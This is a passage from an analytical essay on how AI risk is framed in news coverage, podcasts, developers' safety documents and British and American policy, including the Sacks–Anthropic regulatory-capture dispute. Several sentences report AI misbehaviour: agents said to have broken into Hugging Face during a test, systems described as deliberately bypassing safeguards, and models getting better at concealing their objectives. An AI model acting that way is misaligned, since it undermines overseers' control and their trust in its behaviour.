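| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 2015 | 8% |

The last column adds up Imbrie and colleagues' figures for PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute announcements written by companies and other organisations. PR Newswire was the largest source of framed articles. A count of "news" therefore partly measures what companies wrote about themselves, especially when the subject was how much money AI would make.

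Imbrie and colleagues concluded that outlets for general audiences had converged on the Competition frame, which is a strong conclusion given that the frame appeared in 1.3 percent of the articles about AI in 2020. Only 3,207 of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI were counted as using any of the four frames. Imbrie and colleagues point out that many of the others were plain reports on companies and their finances. The search may also have missed articles that did use a frame. It counted an article as Competition only if a term such as "rivalry" or "arms race" appeared within 20 characters (about three words) of a mention of AI, so it could easily miss an article with two paragraphs on China's lead.

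The query for Killer Robots was looser, since most of its terms could appear anywhere in an article that mentioned AI. They included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", so an article about superintelligence would have fallen into the same category as one about a treaty on military drones. These figures therefore cannot measure how common the extinction frame was. The Competition figures are also a poor measure of the race frame, because they include rivalry between businesses, and Competition articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation.

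### Warnings before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used frame semantics, a theory from linguistics. It holds that a word such as "warn" calls up a standard situation, called a semantic frame, with roles to fill, such as the speaker and the message or topic. A semantic frame is much narrower than the frames that activists promote, because it need not blame anyone or imply a remedy.

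Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The number of articles rose about sixfold, from 132 to 842 a month, although they report a tenfold rise in their abstract. They used software to label the semantic frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The share of the Warning frame roughly tripled after the launch, but danger-related frames as a whole grew less. The proportion of articles with at least one such frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and the Predicament frame, which mostly picks up the word "problem", became less common.

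In about 82 percent of the Warning cases, the words filling at least one role included "AI". The term appeared in the message in 47 percent of cases, in the topic in 30 percent and in the speaker in 18 percent. The speaker figure probably reflects phrases such as "AI experts" more than machines giving warnings. "AI" filled a role by itself only seven times, mostly for grammatical reasons. In "scientists warn that AI could kill us", for example, the message is the whole clause "AI could kill us".

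Two people coded 400 sentences with danger-related semantic frames, half from before the launch and half from after, to identify what the danger was. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from warnings about particular misuses, such as fraud, so it did not simply reflect more talk of extinction. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to about 30 percent of the later sentences.

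The launch of ChatGPT may not explain the whole change, and Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that it does. In the later months, journalists also reported two warnings about AI, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and, at the very end, the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. The mix of outlets changed too. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, and the five Indian sites had published little about AI before the launch. If these outlets favour alarming stories more than the others do, the average would have risen even if no outlet's coverage had become more alarming.

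Software of this kind makes its own errors. For example, it often labelled computer programs as research programmes. Ryazanov and colleagues also left out sentences that refer to AI only as "it", so they would miss a threat if a journalist named the technology in one sentence and described the threat in the next.

### Topics in newspapers and tweets

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) derived its categories from the texts, because a keyword list finds only the frames the researcher has already thought of. The texts were 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts from January 2018 to April 2023. Software gave each word a position in a high-dimensional space, placing words used in similar contexts close together. It then searched for directions in that space from which it could reconstruct the words'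 positions. Each direction is a topic, which the researchers named by looking at the words nearest to it.

The topic labels are the weak point. The words nearest to the Twitter topic labelled "Existential Risk" include "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out", which fit the label well. Those nearest to the newspaper topic "X-risk Campaigns" (x-risk is short for existential risk) include "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", but also "originally appeared", which looks like part of an editor's note under a reprinted article. Here too, autonomous weapons and extinction are grouped together, this time because journalists use similar words around them.

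Anthis and colleagues call their topics "atomic frames", meaning building blocks that people combine into something larger. An entrepreneur might combine the topic of computer chips with that of a new industrial revolution, and a critic might combine chips with fear. The count for chips would go up in both cases.

To find out how people combine these blocks, they held 57 interviews with 44 people who work in AI, some of them in both 2021 and 2023. They identified three main debates: whether AI should follow rules written by experts or learn from data, whether it is a tool or something like a coworker, and whether its development should slow down or speed up. When interviewees discussed moral questions, they tended to emphasise either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. One said that he stopped paying attention whenever he heard a word like "catastrophic". Counting how often newspapers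 print the word would not reveal such a reaction. However, the interviewees came from LinkedIn events about AI, so their reactions may differ from the public's.

### Where opposing arguments divide

Researchers can use language models to count reasons as well as words. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. They first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. It is the only one of the five studies in this section with data from 2025 and 2026, though the data end before the break-in at Hugging Face.

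Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks about AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third merged the results. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions and values. Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and had the models check whether one person could hold both. If not, the models looked for the premises where the two arguments conflicted. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once a root disagreement was settled.

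Yann LeCun, an AI scientist, considers catastrophic risks overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that such precedents don't help when there is no recovering from the first failure. At root, they disagree about a forecast, a causal claim and whether the historical pattern applies to AI.

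Koçak and colleagues analysed 7,526 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. Causal beliefs made up 40.1 percent of root disagreements, forecasts 25.7 percent, current facts 19 percent and values 11.1 percent. In arguments about jobs, forecasts were the most common root disagreement, at 47.8 percent. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about whether AI companions can replace human relationships, but that sample was too small for the researchers to be confident of the difference.

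These results are consistent with Bristow and colleagues' view that the safety and ethics camps disagree mainly about how likely uncontrollable AI is. If so, evidence could in principle narrow the gap. But the pairing compares only people already discussing the same topic, and much of the dispute over framing is about which topic deserves attention. Someone who thinks extinction is a distraction from biased policing may never make an argument the models can match with Yampolskiy's. Values could matter a great deal in choosing a topic but hardly show up in these figures.

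The main risk with this method is that a model may supply a premise the speaker never held. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the models had to fill in. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196 of them. That is reassuring about the extraction, but it is harder to judge which premise two people really disagree about, and speakers might still reject a plausible reconstruction. The podcast's guests were also chosen by one host, and many are scientists and executives, so the percentages describe an argument among prominent people.

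### Frequency and approval

Koçak and colleagues record which side a speaker is on, information that a keyword query misses. A columnist who ridicules the idea that AI will wipe out humanity uses many of the same words as a campaigner who believes it, so an article by either adds one to the count. A widely mocked frame can therefore look successful. In Ruud Koopmans's terms, keyword counts measure a frame's visibility but not its legitimacy.

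Counting how often a frame appears also doesn't measure whether it persuades anyone. Readers can see a warning every week and ignore it, or draw a conclusion that its author would hate. Anthis and colleagues suggest that investors may hear the message "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" as just "superintelligence is coming". They point out that Sam Altman has described Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for slowing AI down to prevent extinction, as critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This anecdote shows that a warning can have the opposite of its intended effect, but they did not test how often that happens.

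### Whether the public leads Congress

To find out whether talk about AI influences anyone, researchers have to connect it to later events. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether members of the US Congress take up AI when the public does, and whether the public's framing of AI makes a difference. Many governments and companies say that the public should have a voice in AI policy, particularly on its social and ethical effects. Schiff therefore tested whether the public had more influence on those issues than on other aspects of AI policy.

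He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He then counted three frames with lists of keywords:

- **Innovation** is the economic frame, with words such as "growth", "invest" and "productivity".
- **Competition** is the geopolitical frame, close to the race frame, with words such as "China", "arms race" and "military".
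- **Ethics** covers social and moral effects, with words such as "bias", "privacy", "rights" and "safe".

A text counted towards a frame if it contained at least one of that frame's keywords, and it could count towards all three frames. Schiff kept a keyword only if at least 75 percent of its uses in a random sample fitted the frame. He also tested the keywords against 1,000 public and 1,000 congressional tweets that he coded by hand. Precision was between 0.86 and 0.98. Recall was lowest for public tweets about ethics, at 0.70, which means the keywords missed three in ten of them.

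The keyword lists work better on tweets than on long articles. The innovation keywords include "billion", "change", "potential" and "rise", and most newspaper features contain at least one of these words. About 90 percent of the *New York Times* articles counted as innovation, more than two-thirds counted as ethics, and more than two-thirds counted as competition. Schiff did not check the newspaper results by hand because the newspaper was secondary to his question.

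For the main test, he added up the tweets for each week and estimated this equation:

*y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*x*ₜ + εₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the number of tweets by Congress in week *t*, and *x*ₜ is the number by the public. The coefficient β₁ measures how the two move together. Any two series that both grow over three years will look related, so Schiff removed trends where necessary. He modelled the error term εₜ with ARIMA, a standard time-series model, because each week's count depends on earlier weeks. He then swapped the two groups to test the opposite direction.

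The table shows how much one group's weekly tweets changed, relative to that group's average, when the other group's tweets rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week variation. The p-value is the probability of an association at least this strong if none existed.

| Tweets about AI | Change in Congress when the public tweets more | p-value | Change in the public when Congress tweets more | p-value |
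|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +22.4% | 0.003 | +2.4% | 0.002 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 | +1.7% | 0.042 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 | +2.8% | 0.161 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 | +1.4% | 0.694 |

Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but has no special influence on ethics. The finding on ethics is sound, but it does not show that Congress ignores what the public says on the subject. Members of Congress posted only about two tweets a week about ethics, so a real effect of 13 percent could easily fail to reach significance. The data do not show that the effect for ethics is either smaller or larger than the effect for innovation, and a special role for the public would require a larger one.

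The claim that the public leads is less well supported. The equation compares the two groups within the same week, so it cannot show who moved first, and the p-values are nearly the same in both directions. The gap between 22 percent and 2 percent is probably due in large part to scale, because a weekly count that averages about seven congressional tweets varies far more in percentage terms than one that averages 31,000 public tweets. A product launch or a hearing could also have prompted both groups to post. Schiff warns against a causal reading.

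Schiff therefore ran a second model, a vector autoregression, which uses the previous two weeks of data on the public, Congress and the newspaper together to predict the next week. Public tweets accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had no comparable influence on the public. This is better evidence that the public leads. But when he used only earlier weeks in the simpler model, the effects were small and not statistically significant. It seems that either any influence works within days or something outside the data moves both groups.

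The "public" here also means people who add #AI to their tweets, many of whom probably work in technology or sell it. The ethics frame appeared in only 5 to 8 percent of their posts. Among members of Congress, it grew from almost nothing in 2017 to about half of tweets about AI by the end of 2019, so members must have got much of their interest in ethics from elsewhere. Schiff's ethics keywords also include "threat" and "human control", so a tweet about extinction would have counted alongside one about biased hiring software. Anyone repeating the test on more recent data would need to separate the two.

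## How developers describe the risks of their own products

A developer can use the word "safety" for preventing a chatbot from insulting people or from helping someone build a biological weapon, so counting the word in its documents reveals little. An analyst has to read the documents closely to find out which danger the company has in mind and whom it expects to deal with it. In critical discourse analysis, the analyst looks for how language makes an arrangement of power seem natural, asking who acts in a text, which comparisons the writer relies on and what the writer leaves out. For example, a developer that writes "harms may emerge after deployment" rather than "we released a product that hurt people" leaves out its own role in the harm.

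De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose the companies by their chatbots' market share, and left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and collected the top 25 results. The final set, complete by July 2025, contained 38 updates on matters such as new policies, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages. Two of the researchers developed a list of codes and tested it on random batches of documents, and one of them then coded the whole set. The researchers examined, in turn, what the companies discuss as safety, how they discuss it, and what assumptions the documents share.

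The researchers' search terms included "responsibility", "accountability" and "mitigation", and all three reappear among the main themes they found. Because the search terms shaped the findings, the study can't show how much these themes matter to the companies compared with, say, growth. It is more useful for showing what the companies mean by the words.

### Responsibility and accountability

De and colleagues distinguish responsibility for preventing future harm from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. They found that the three companies expressed plenty of responsibility. OpenAI even wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." All three also assigned some of the work to others, saying that governments should provide guidance, outside researchers should collaborate, and users should follow the rules and report problems. Google worried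 that users might trust a system's answers too much.

The companies rarely specified who would answer for harm, though Google advised governments to change general liability rules only after thorough research had shown that existing contract, tort and other laws had failed. De and colleagues treat this as wariness of outside control, which seems fair. But existing law still provides some accountability because an injured person can sue under it. Under Google's approach, that person would have to find out in court whether existing law fits the new product.

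The developers' documents describe their internal governance bodies at length. OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, who would therefore help oversee the safety of products he was responsible for. Anthropic asked for regulation "as surgical as possible" and warned that burdensome or illogical rules would hurt efforts to prevent catastrophes. Google thought that self-regulation, alone or shared with government, worked best in the vast majority of cases. It made an exception for some contentious uses of AI, where it said leaving the decision to companies "would be undemocratic".

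De and colleagues interpret that exception as a way for Google to reinforce its authority over everything else, though a less suspicious reader could take it as a concession. The researchers say openly that they want to caution their own field, human-computer interaction, against legitimising corporate descriptions. They also draw on feminist scholarship for a broad definition of safety that includes equitable access and accountability. By that definition, a company that treats safety mainly as technical testing falls short even if its tests work. Their standpoint also makes some conclusions hard to refute, because it lets them interpret opposition to a rule as resisting oversight and a request for one as shaping it. A reader sympathetic to the companies could still confirm the gap in accountability from the same documents, but the claims about what the wording is meant to achieve depend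 much more on the reader's own standpoint.

### Safety as a process that never ends

All three companies list a wide range of risks, from biased answers to weapons of mass destruction, and present safety as a cycle of testing, release, monitoring and repair. "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," OpenAI wrote. De and colleagues object that this emphasis on unpredictability gives companies leeway for failure. It does, but OpenAI's statement can still be true. A bigger weakness is its assumption that testing in the lab is safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, before OpenAI could have learned anything from a public release.

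The companies also explain AI through older technologies. Anthropic compared its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and to test flights of new aircraft. The comparison suggests stricter regulation than the "surgical" rules Anthropic wanted, because reactors and airlines need a government licence to operate. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has also used the nuclear industry as a warning against "reactive" and "restrictive" regulation, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

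De and colleagues did not study readers, so they cannot say whether these comparisons frighten people, reassure them or go unnoticed. Finding out would require interviews or experiments.

### Different companies, different dangers

Developers use a common vocabulary, but their positions differ in some ways. In a document probably from around 2023 (it calls GPT-4 the company's latest model), OpenAI is mostly concerned with uses and abuses that nobody can foresee. It proposes to release new systems gradually to a widening group of people and improve them along the way. In its charter, OpenAI goes further and treats building the technology as part of the remedy, arguing that it must be at the cutting edge to deal with AI's effects on society because advocacy alone would not be enough.

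In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) reported that by June 2026 both companies had published papers in favour of a global slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems. A slowdown would restrain what companies build, whereas gradual release, which OpenAI had called for earlier, restrains only what reaches the public. In the same fortnight, both companies released new flagship models and filed to go public.

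Google uses more domestic examples to explain how a system can satisfy its instructions and still fail its owner. A cleaning robot told to remove visible dirt might hide it under the carpet, and a robot barista told to deliver coffee as fast as possible might throw the cup. Elsewhere, Google warns of systems that recognise a conflict with human instructions and deliberately bypass safeguards. Yet the remedies De and colleagues quote are mild, mainly existing law, shared technical standards and, in comments on the American government's AI Action Plan, a "pro-innovation" approach. The robot examples and the passages on liability and self-regulation come from one document, so they may not represent Google's settled view.

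Meta's leaders avoided the extinction frame. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubted many of the more futuristic predictions. His position resembles the present-harms frame but does not blame large companies. Meta was also giving away its models for others to download and modify, which rules aimed at extinction risk might have restricted. A developer could therefore have a business reason to play down the danger, as well as to play it up.

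Anthropic has used the most alarming language of these companies. Clark told Politico that in 2025 he and the company would be "more forthright" about AI, especially about how fast powerful systems were arriving. That October, he published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given to a conference of AI insiders in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He told the audience that he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors.

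Clark's proposals were mild compared with the danger he described. He wanted developers to listen to unions, religious leaders and other groups, and he wanted the public to demand information from companies like his. He thought people anxious about jobs should force developers to share economic data, and people anxious about misaligned systems should force them to publish details about misalignment. Disclosure might help the public decide what to do about a dangerous system, but it wouldn't restrain the system.

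### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied to Clark on X on October 14, 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

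Regulatory capture usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates. Sacks means a more specific scheme, which Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. In his account, Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and the rules then eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors. Clark said in his speech that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things," meaning that a government can do more once voters are alarmed. The remark fits Sacks's account well, though a campaigner with nothing to sell could have made the same observation.

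Clark called the attack "perplexing" and insisted that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered at length a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He hardly mentioned creatures or fear. Instead, he listed Anthropic's government contracts, praised President Trump's AI plan and argued that the real threat to American leadership was the sale of American chips to China. One founder had published a speech close to the extinction frame, and eight days later another defended the company with the race frame. This shows how quickly a company can change its emphasis when it wants to win over an administration, though it doesn't prove either man insincere, since someone can fear both uncontrollable AI and Chinese control of it.

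The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. Gavin Baker, an investor, criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, as Kahn reported. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. He added that whether regulation helps large companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Sacks then warned that a regulator for AI would be like the DMV, the American agencies that license drivers and are notorious for their queues, and that it would handicap the United States against China.

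### Testing the capture argument

Amodei's claim about Anthropic's proposals can be tested, and so can the accusation of capture, if the people making it say in advance which rules would serve the company. A rule keeps out competitors when a large company can absorb the cost and a small one can't, as with an expensive licence or months of compulsory testing. A developer seeking capture would be expected to support such rules and oppose exemptions for small companies.

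The best test so far is SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025. It protects whistleblowers and requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, saying the choice was between governing AI "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". The table compares the companies' positions on this and other rules with those expected under a capture strategy.

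| Proposal | What a company seeking capture would do | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt smaller companies from SB 53 | Oppose it | Anthropic supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it |
| Pass SB 53 | Support it | Anthropic did; OpenAI said only after its passage that it could "live with it" |
| Block state AI laws for ten years | Oppose it | Anthropic opposed it |
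| Create new liability for AI developers | Support it, if small rivals could not afford the claims | Google advised caution |

The exemption is the strongest evidence against Sacks's accusation. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year by October 2025, far above the threshold, so the company had asked for a law that would bind it and spare the start-ups he accused it of harming. OpenAI's behaviour also counts against his accusation. If warning of danger were a way to get rules that protect the biggest developers, OpenAI had as much to gain as Anthropic. But AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking With Tech Opposition* reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to California's governor in August 2025 to argue against regulation that might drive start-ups out of the state, though the letter didn't name SB 53. Like Sacks, OpenAI cited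 concern for start-ups as a reason to oppose regulation.

A narrower version of the capture argument is still plausible. Anthropic had already published a policy on catastrophic risks, so a law requiring such documents would require little extra work from it while obliging other large developers to catch up. That would give it an advantage over its biggest rivals, though not over start-ups. Sacks could also argue that exemptions shrink once a state has a regulator and regularly passes AI laws. One of Amodei's replies is also weak. He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. That reasoning applies to start-ups that build apps on Claude, Anthropic's model, but not to those that compete with Anthropic by training their own models.

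Some positions are no evidence of whether a company is motivated by commercial interest or sincere belief. Restricting chip sales to China hinders Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Amodei may also believe it protects the United States. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has the opposite commercial interest, and its objections could be equally sincere.

De and colleagues also explain the companies' statements by self-interest, but they think developers talk about safety partly to keep outside regulators at a distance, whereas Sacks thinks Anthropic does so to bring regulators in. Self-interest is consistent with either aim, just as "resonance" can explain any campaign once its outcome is known. On SB 53, however, Sacks's explanation did poorly, and De and colleagues' explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic.

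Kahn points out that avoiding capture doesn't require giving up regulation, because a rule can favour big companies somewhat and still be worth having. Large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and most people want the kitchens inspected.

### Warnings as advertising

The marketing version of the argument, which does not involve a regulator, is that a company advertises a product's power by calling it dangerous. John Thickstun made this argument about OpenAI. De and colleagues cannot test it because they excluded marketing material from their collection as irrelevant to safety.

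Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. They accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings caused the increase. They offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both attracted investors and made people worry. Their argument is reasonable for the industry as a whole, but a single company could still use warnings to stand out from its competitors.

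Investors disagree about the effect of these warnings. In the remarks that set off the August 2026 exchange, Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to data centres. If he is right, the warnings are bad publicity, though the same warning may both impress investors and persuade a town to refuse a data centre.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public meant that it would soon have to describe its risks in a document that its officers and directors sign and file with the American securities regulator. In September 2026 The State of AI, a website, argued that extinction had been an "unusually cheap" subject for the company, useful for setting it apart from its rivals, but that the filing changed the stakes. That view is reasonable, since investors can sue over misleading statements in such a document.

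Anthropic warned in its prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The company added that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline". It also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that risks fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of its rival SpaceX.

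Anthropic kept these warnings once lawyers were involved, so they are hard to dismiss as a slogan, but they are weaker evidence of what its executives believe. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, and after years of public warnings Anthropic could hardly have left this one out. The length of its risk section also proves little. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's section and 15,600 in Meta's, but also 50,400 in the one from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Anthropic also used the filing to appeal to investors. The founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers", and the company presented the share sale as a step towards reducing those dangers.

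### Interest, sincerity and truth

An executive can profit from a warning and still believe it. Someone convinced that AI will soon be extremely powerful has reason to invest in it, to fear it and to want a say in the rules. Clark connected the belief to the investment when he told his audience that developers were "putting our money down on this prediction". In such a case, the belief may have led to the financial interest as well as the other way round.

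Choices that harm a company's own interests are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. The American government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump announced that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm". This suggests that Anthropic meant what it had said about those uses. The refusal is weaker evidence of its sincerity about extinction, because the most obvious sacrifice on that issue would be to stop building more capable models, which Anthropic has not done.

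De and colleagues had only what the companies chose to publish, which cannot reveal private motives. Internal messages might reveal more. Readers therefore have to judge how much weight to give a speaker who has something to gain. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *5 Questions for Jack Clark* that he tends to ignore such predictions from AI companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy. He took Clark more seriously because of the newsletter Clark had written for years.

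Having good reason to suspect someone's motive for making a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper by Swoboda and colleagues, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in defending warnings of catastrophe. The paper may still be right that ChatGPT better explains the investment boom. Likewise, outside researchers with access to Anthropic's models can test whether the models conceal their objectives, whatever the company hopes to gain by warning that they do.

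## How governments redefine the problem

Developers have to persuade officials to accept their description of AI risk, while officials can write their own into the name of an agency, the agenda of a summit or the terms of a government contract. Officials who rename an institution usually publish its tasks too, so readers can compare the new name with the work.

### Britain in 2023

In 2022, British ministers favoured a "pro-innovation" policy. They told existing regulators to oversee uses of AI with a light touch, and left the technology itself unregulated. ChatGPT's release late that year raised doubts that this was enough, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 the government set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks, and hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

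Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the shift to policymakers' ideas. In her account, new generative models set off widespread fear of "existential threats", policymakers perceived a crisis, and framing AI as a threat to humanity's public interest led Britain to change how it governed the technology. The timing fits her account, since Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on June 7, 2023, eight days after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement.

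It is harder to show that the frame caused the change. The fear of extinction and the sudden success of ChatGPT arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate by studying one country. European Union politicians heard the same warnings and, unlike Britain, decided to regulate the development of the most capable models. The frame may therefore explain why British ministers acted, but it can't explain their choice of remedy.

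The shift was also smaller than the word "crisis" suggests. Britain's new government promised in 2024 to regulate the most advanced AI but had not done so a year later. Hersey (2026) reported that by March 2026 the minister for AI was saying the testing institute needed no extra legal powers, because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Britain had set up an institution to study dangerous models without placing any new legal duty on developers to build them differently.

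Cheung both criticizes the extinction frame and studies its history. In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), she called the threat of extinction "purported" and worried more about machines crowding people out of the online spaces where they talk and learn. She also warned that "the public interest" is so vague that officials can use it to justify what they already want to do. Her views probably affect which parts of the British story interest her, but they are no reason to doubt that policy changed.

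### Kamala Harris's reply in London

On November 1, 2023, the day before she joined the Bletchley summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris argued that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence, but she also applied the word "existential" to harms to individuals. She described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

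The redefinition was deliberate, as a White House official's background note listed "Defining AI Safety" among the goals of Harris's speech (American Presidency Project, 2023). In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) interprets Harris's question as challenging the summit's framing by asking whose safety is at stake. He calls safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for groups to work together without agreeing on what it means.

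Harris's counter-frame doesn't fit neatly into any of Benford and Hunt's four types, since she accepted the problem and attacked neither the remedy nor the organisers' character. Instead, she extended someone else's frame. Her examples are stronger than the extinction statement in that listeners can picture the victims and she named a culprit, companies that "prioritize profit over the wellbeing of their customers". Both of her examples of threats to humanity involve people misusing AI, and she did not mention machines escaping human control.

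A definition this broad does not help an agency with limited staff choose between biological weapons and insurance algorithms. It is also politically vulnerable, because when "safety" covers bias and disinformation as well as weapons, an opponent who objects to including the first two can reject the word itself, as Harris's successor did 15 months later.

### New names for summits and institutes

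The summits changed in focus as well as in name. Bletchley focused explicitly on advanced capabilities and extreme risks, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, and left wider social questions to bodies such as the United Nations. The French hosts called the February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Its main themes were innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access for everyone, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was about "impact" and who can benefit from AI, according to Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026). The expert panel established at Bletchley still went on to produce the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio.

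The changes have several plausible causes. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, mentions changes of government, competing priorities and a growing sense of competition. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the refusal as a sign that Britain was aligning itself with American priorities. A British spokesman quoted by Newsday (2025) denied this and said the statement did not adequately address national security. If he meant it, Britain refused to sign partly because the summit had moved too far away from the dangers of AI.

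Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". But the same release said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would gain a team to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would continue to test whether AI could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The new name therefore fit most of the existing work but excluded part of what Harris had wanted "safety" to mean.

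Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller account in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He explained that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also cited Bengio's report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", as well as from malicious people using them. So the institute's remit still included the possibility that AI could act against its makers' wishes, but Kyle raised this with a specialist committee, while the press release for the public had mentioned only threats from people.

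In June 2025, 19 months after Harris announced the American institute in London, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangerous capabilities. Its new tasks were to assess the state of international AI competition, look for hidden backdoors in rivals' systems, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

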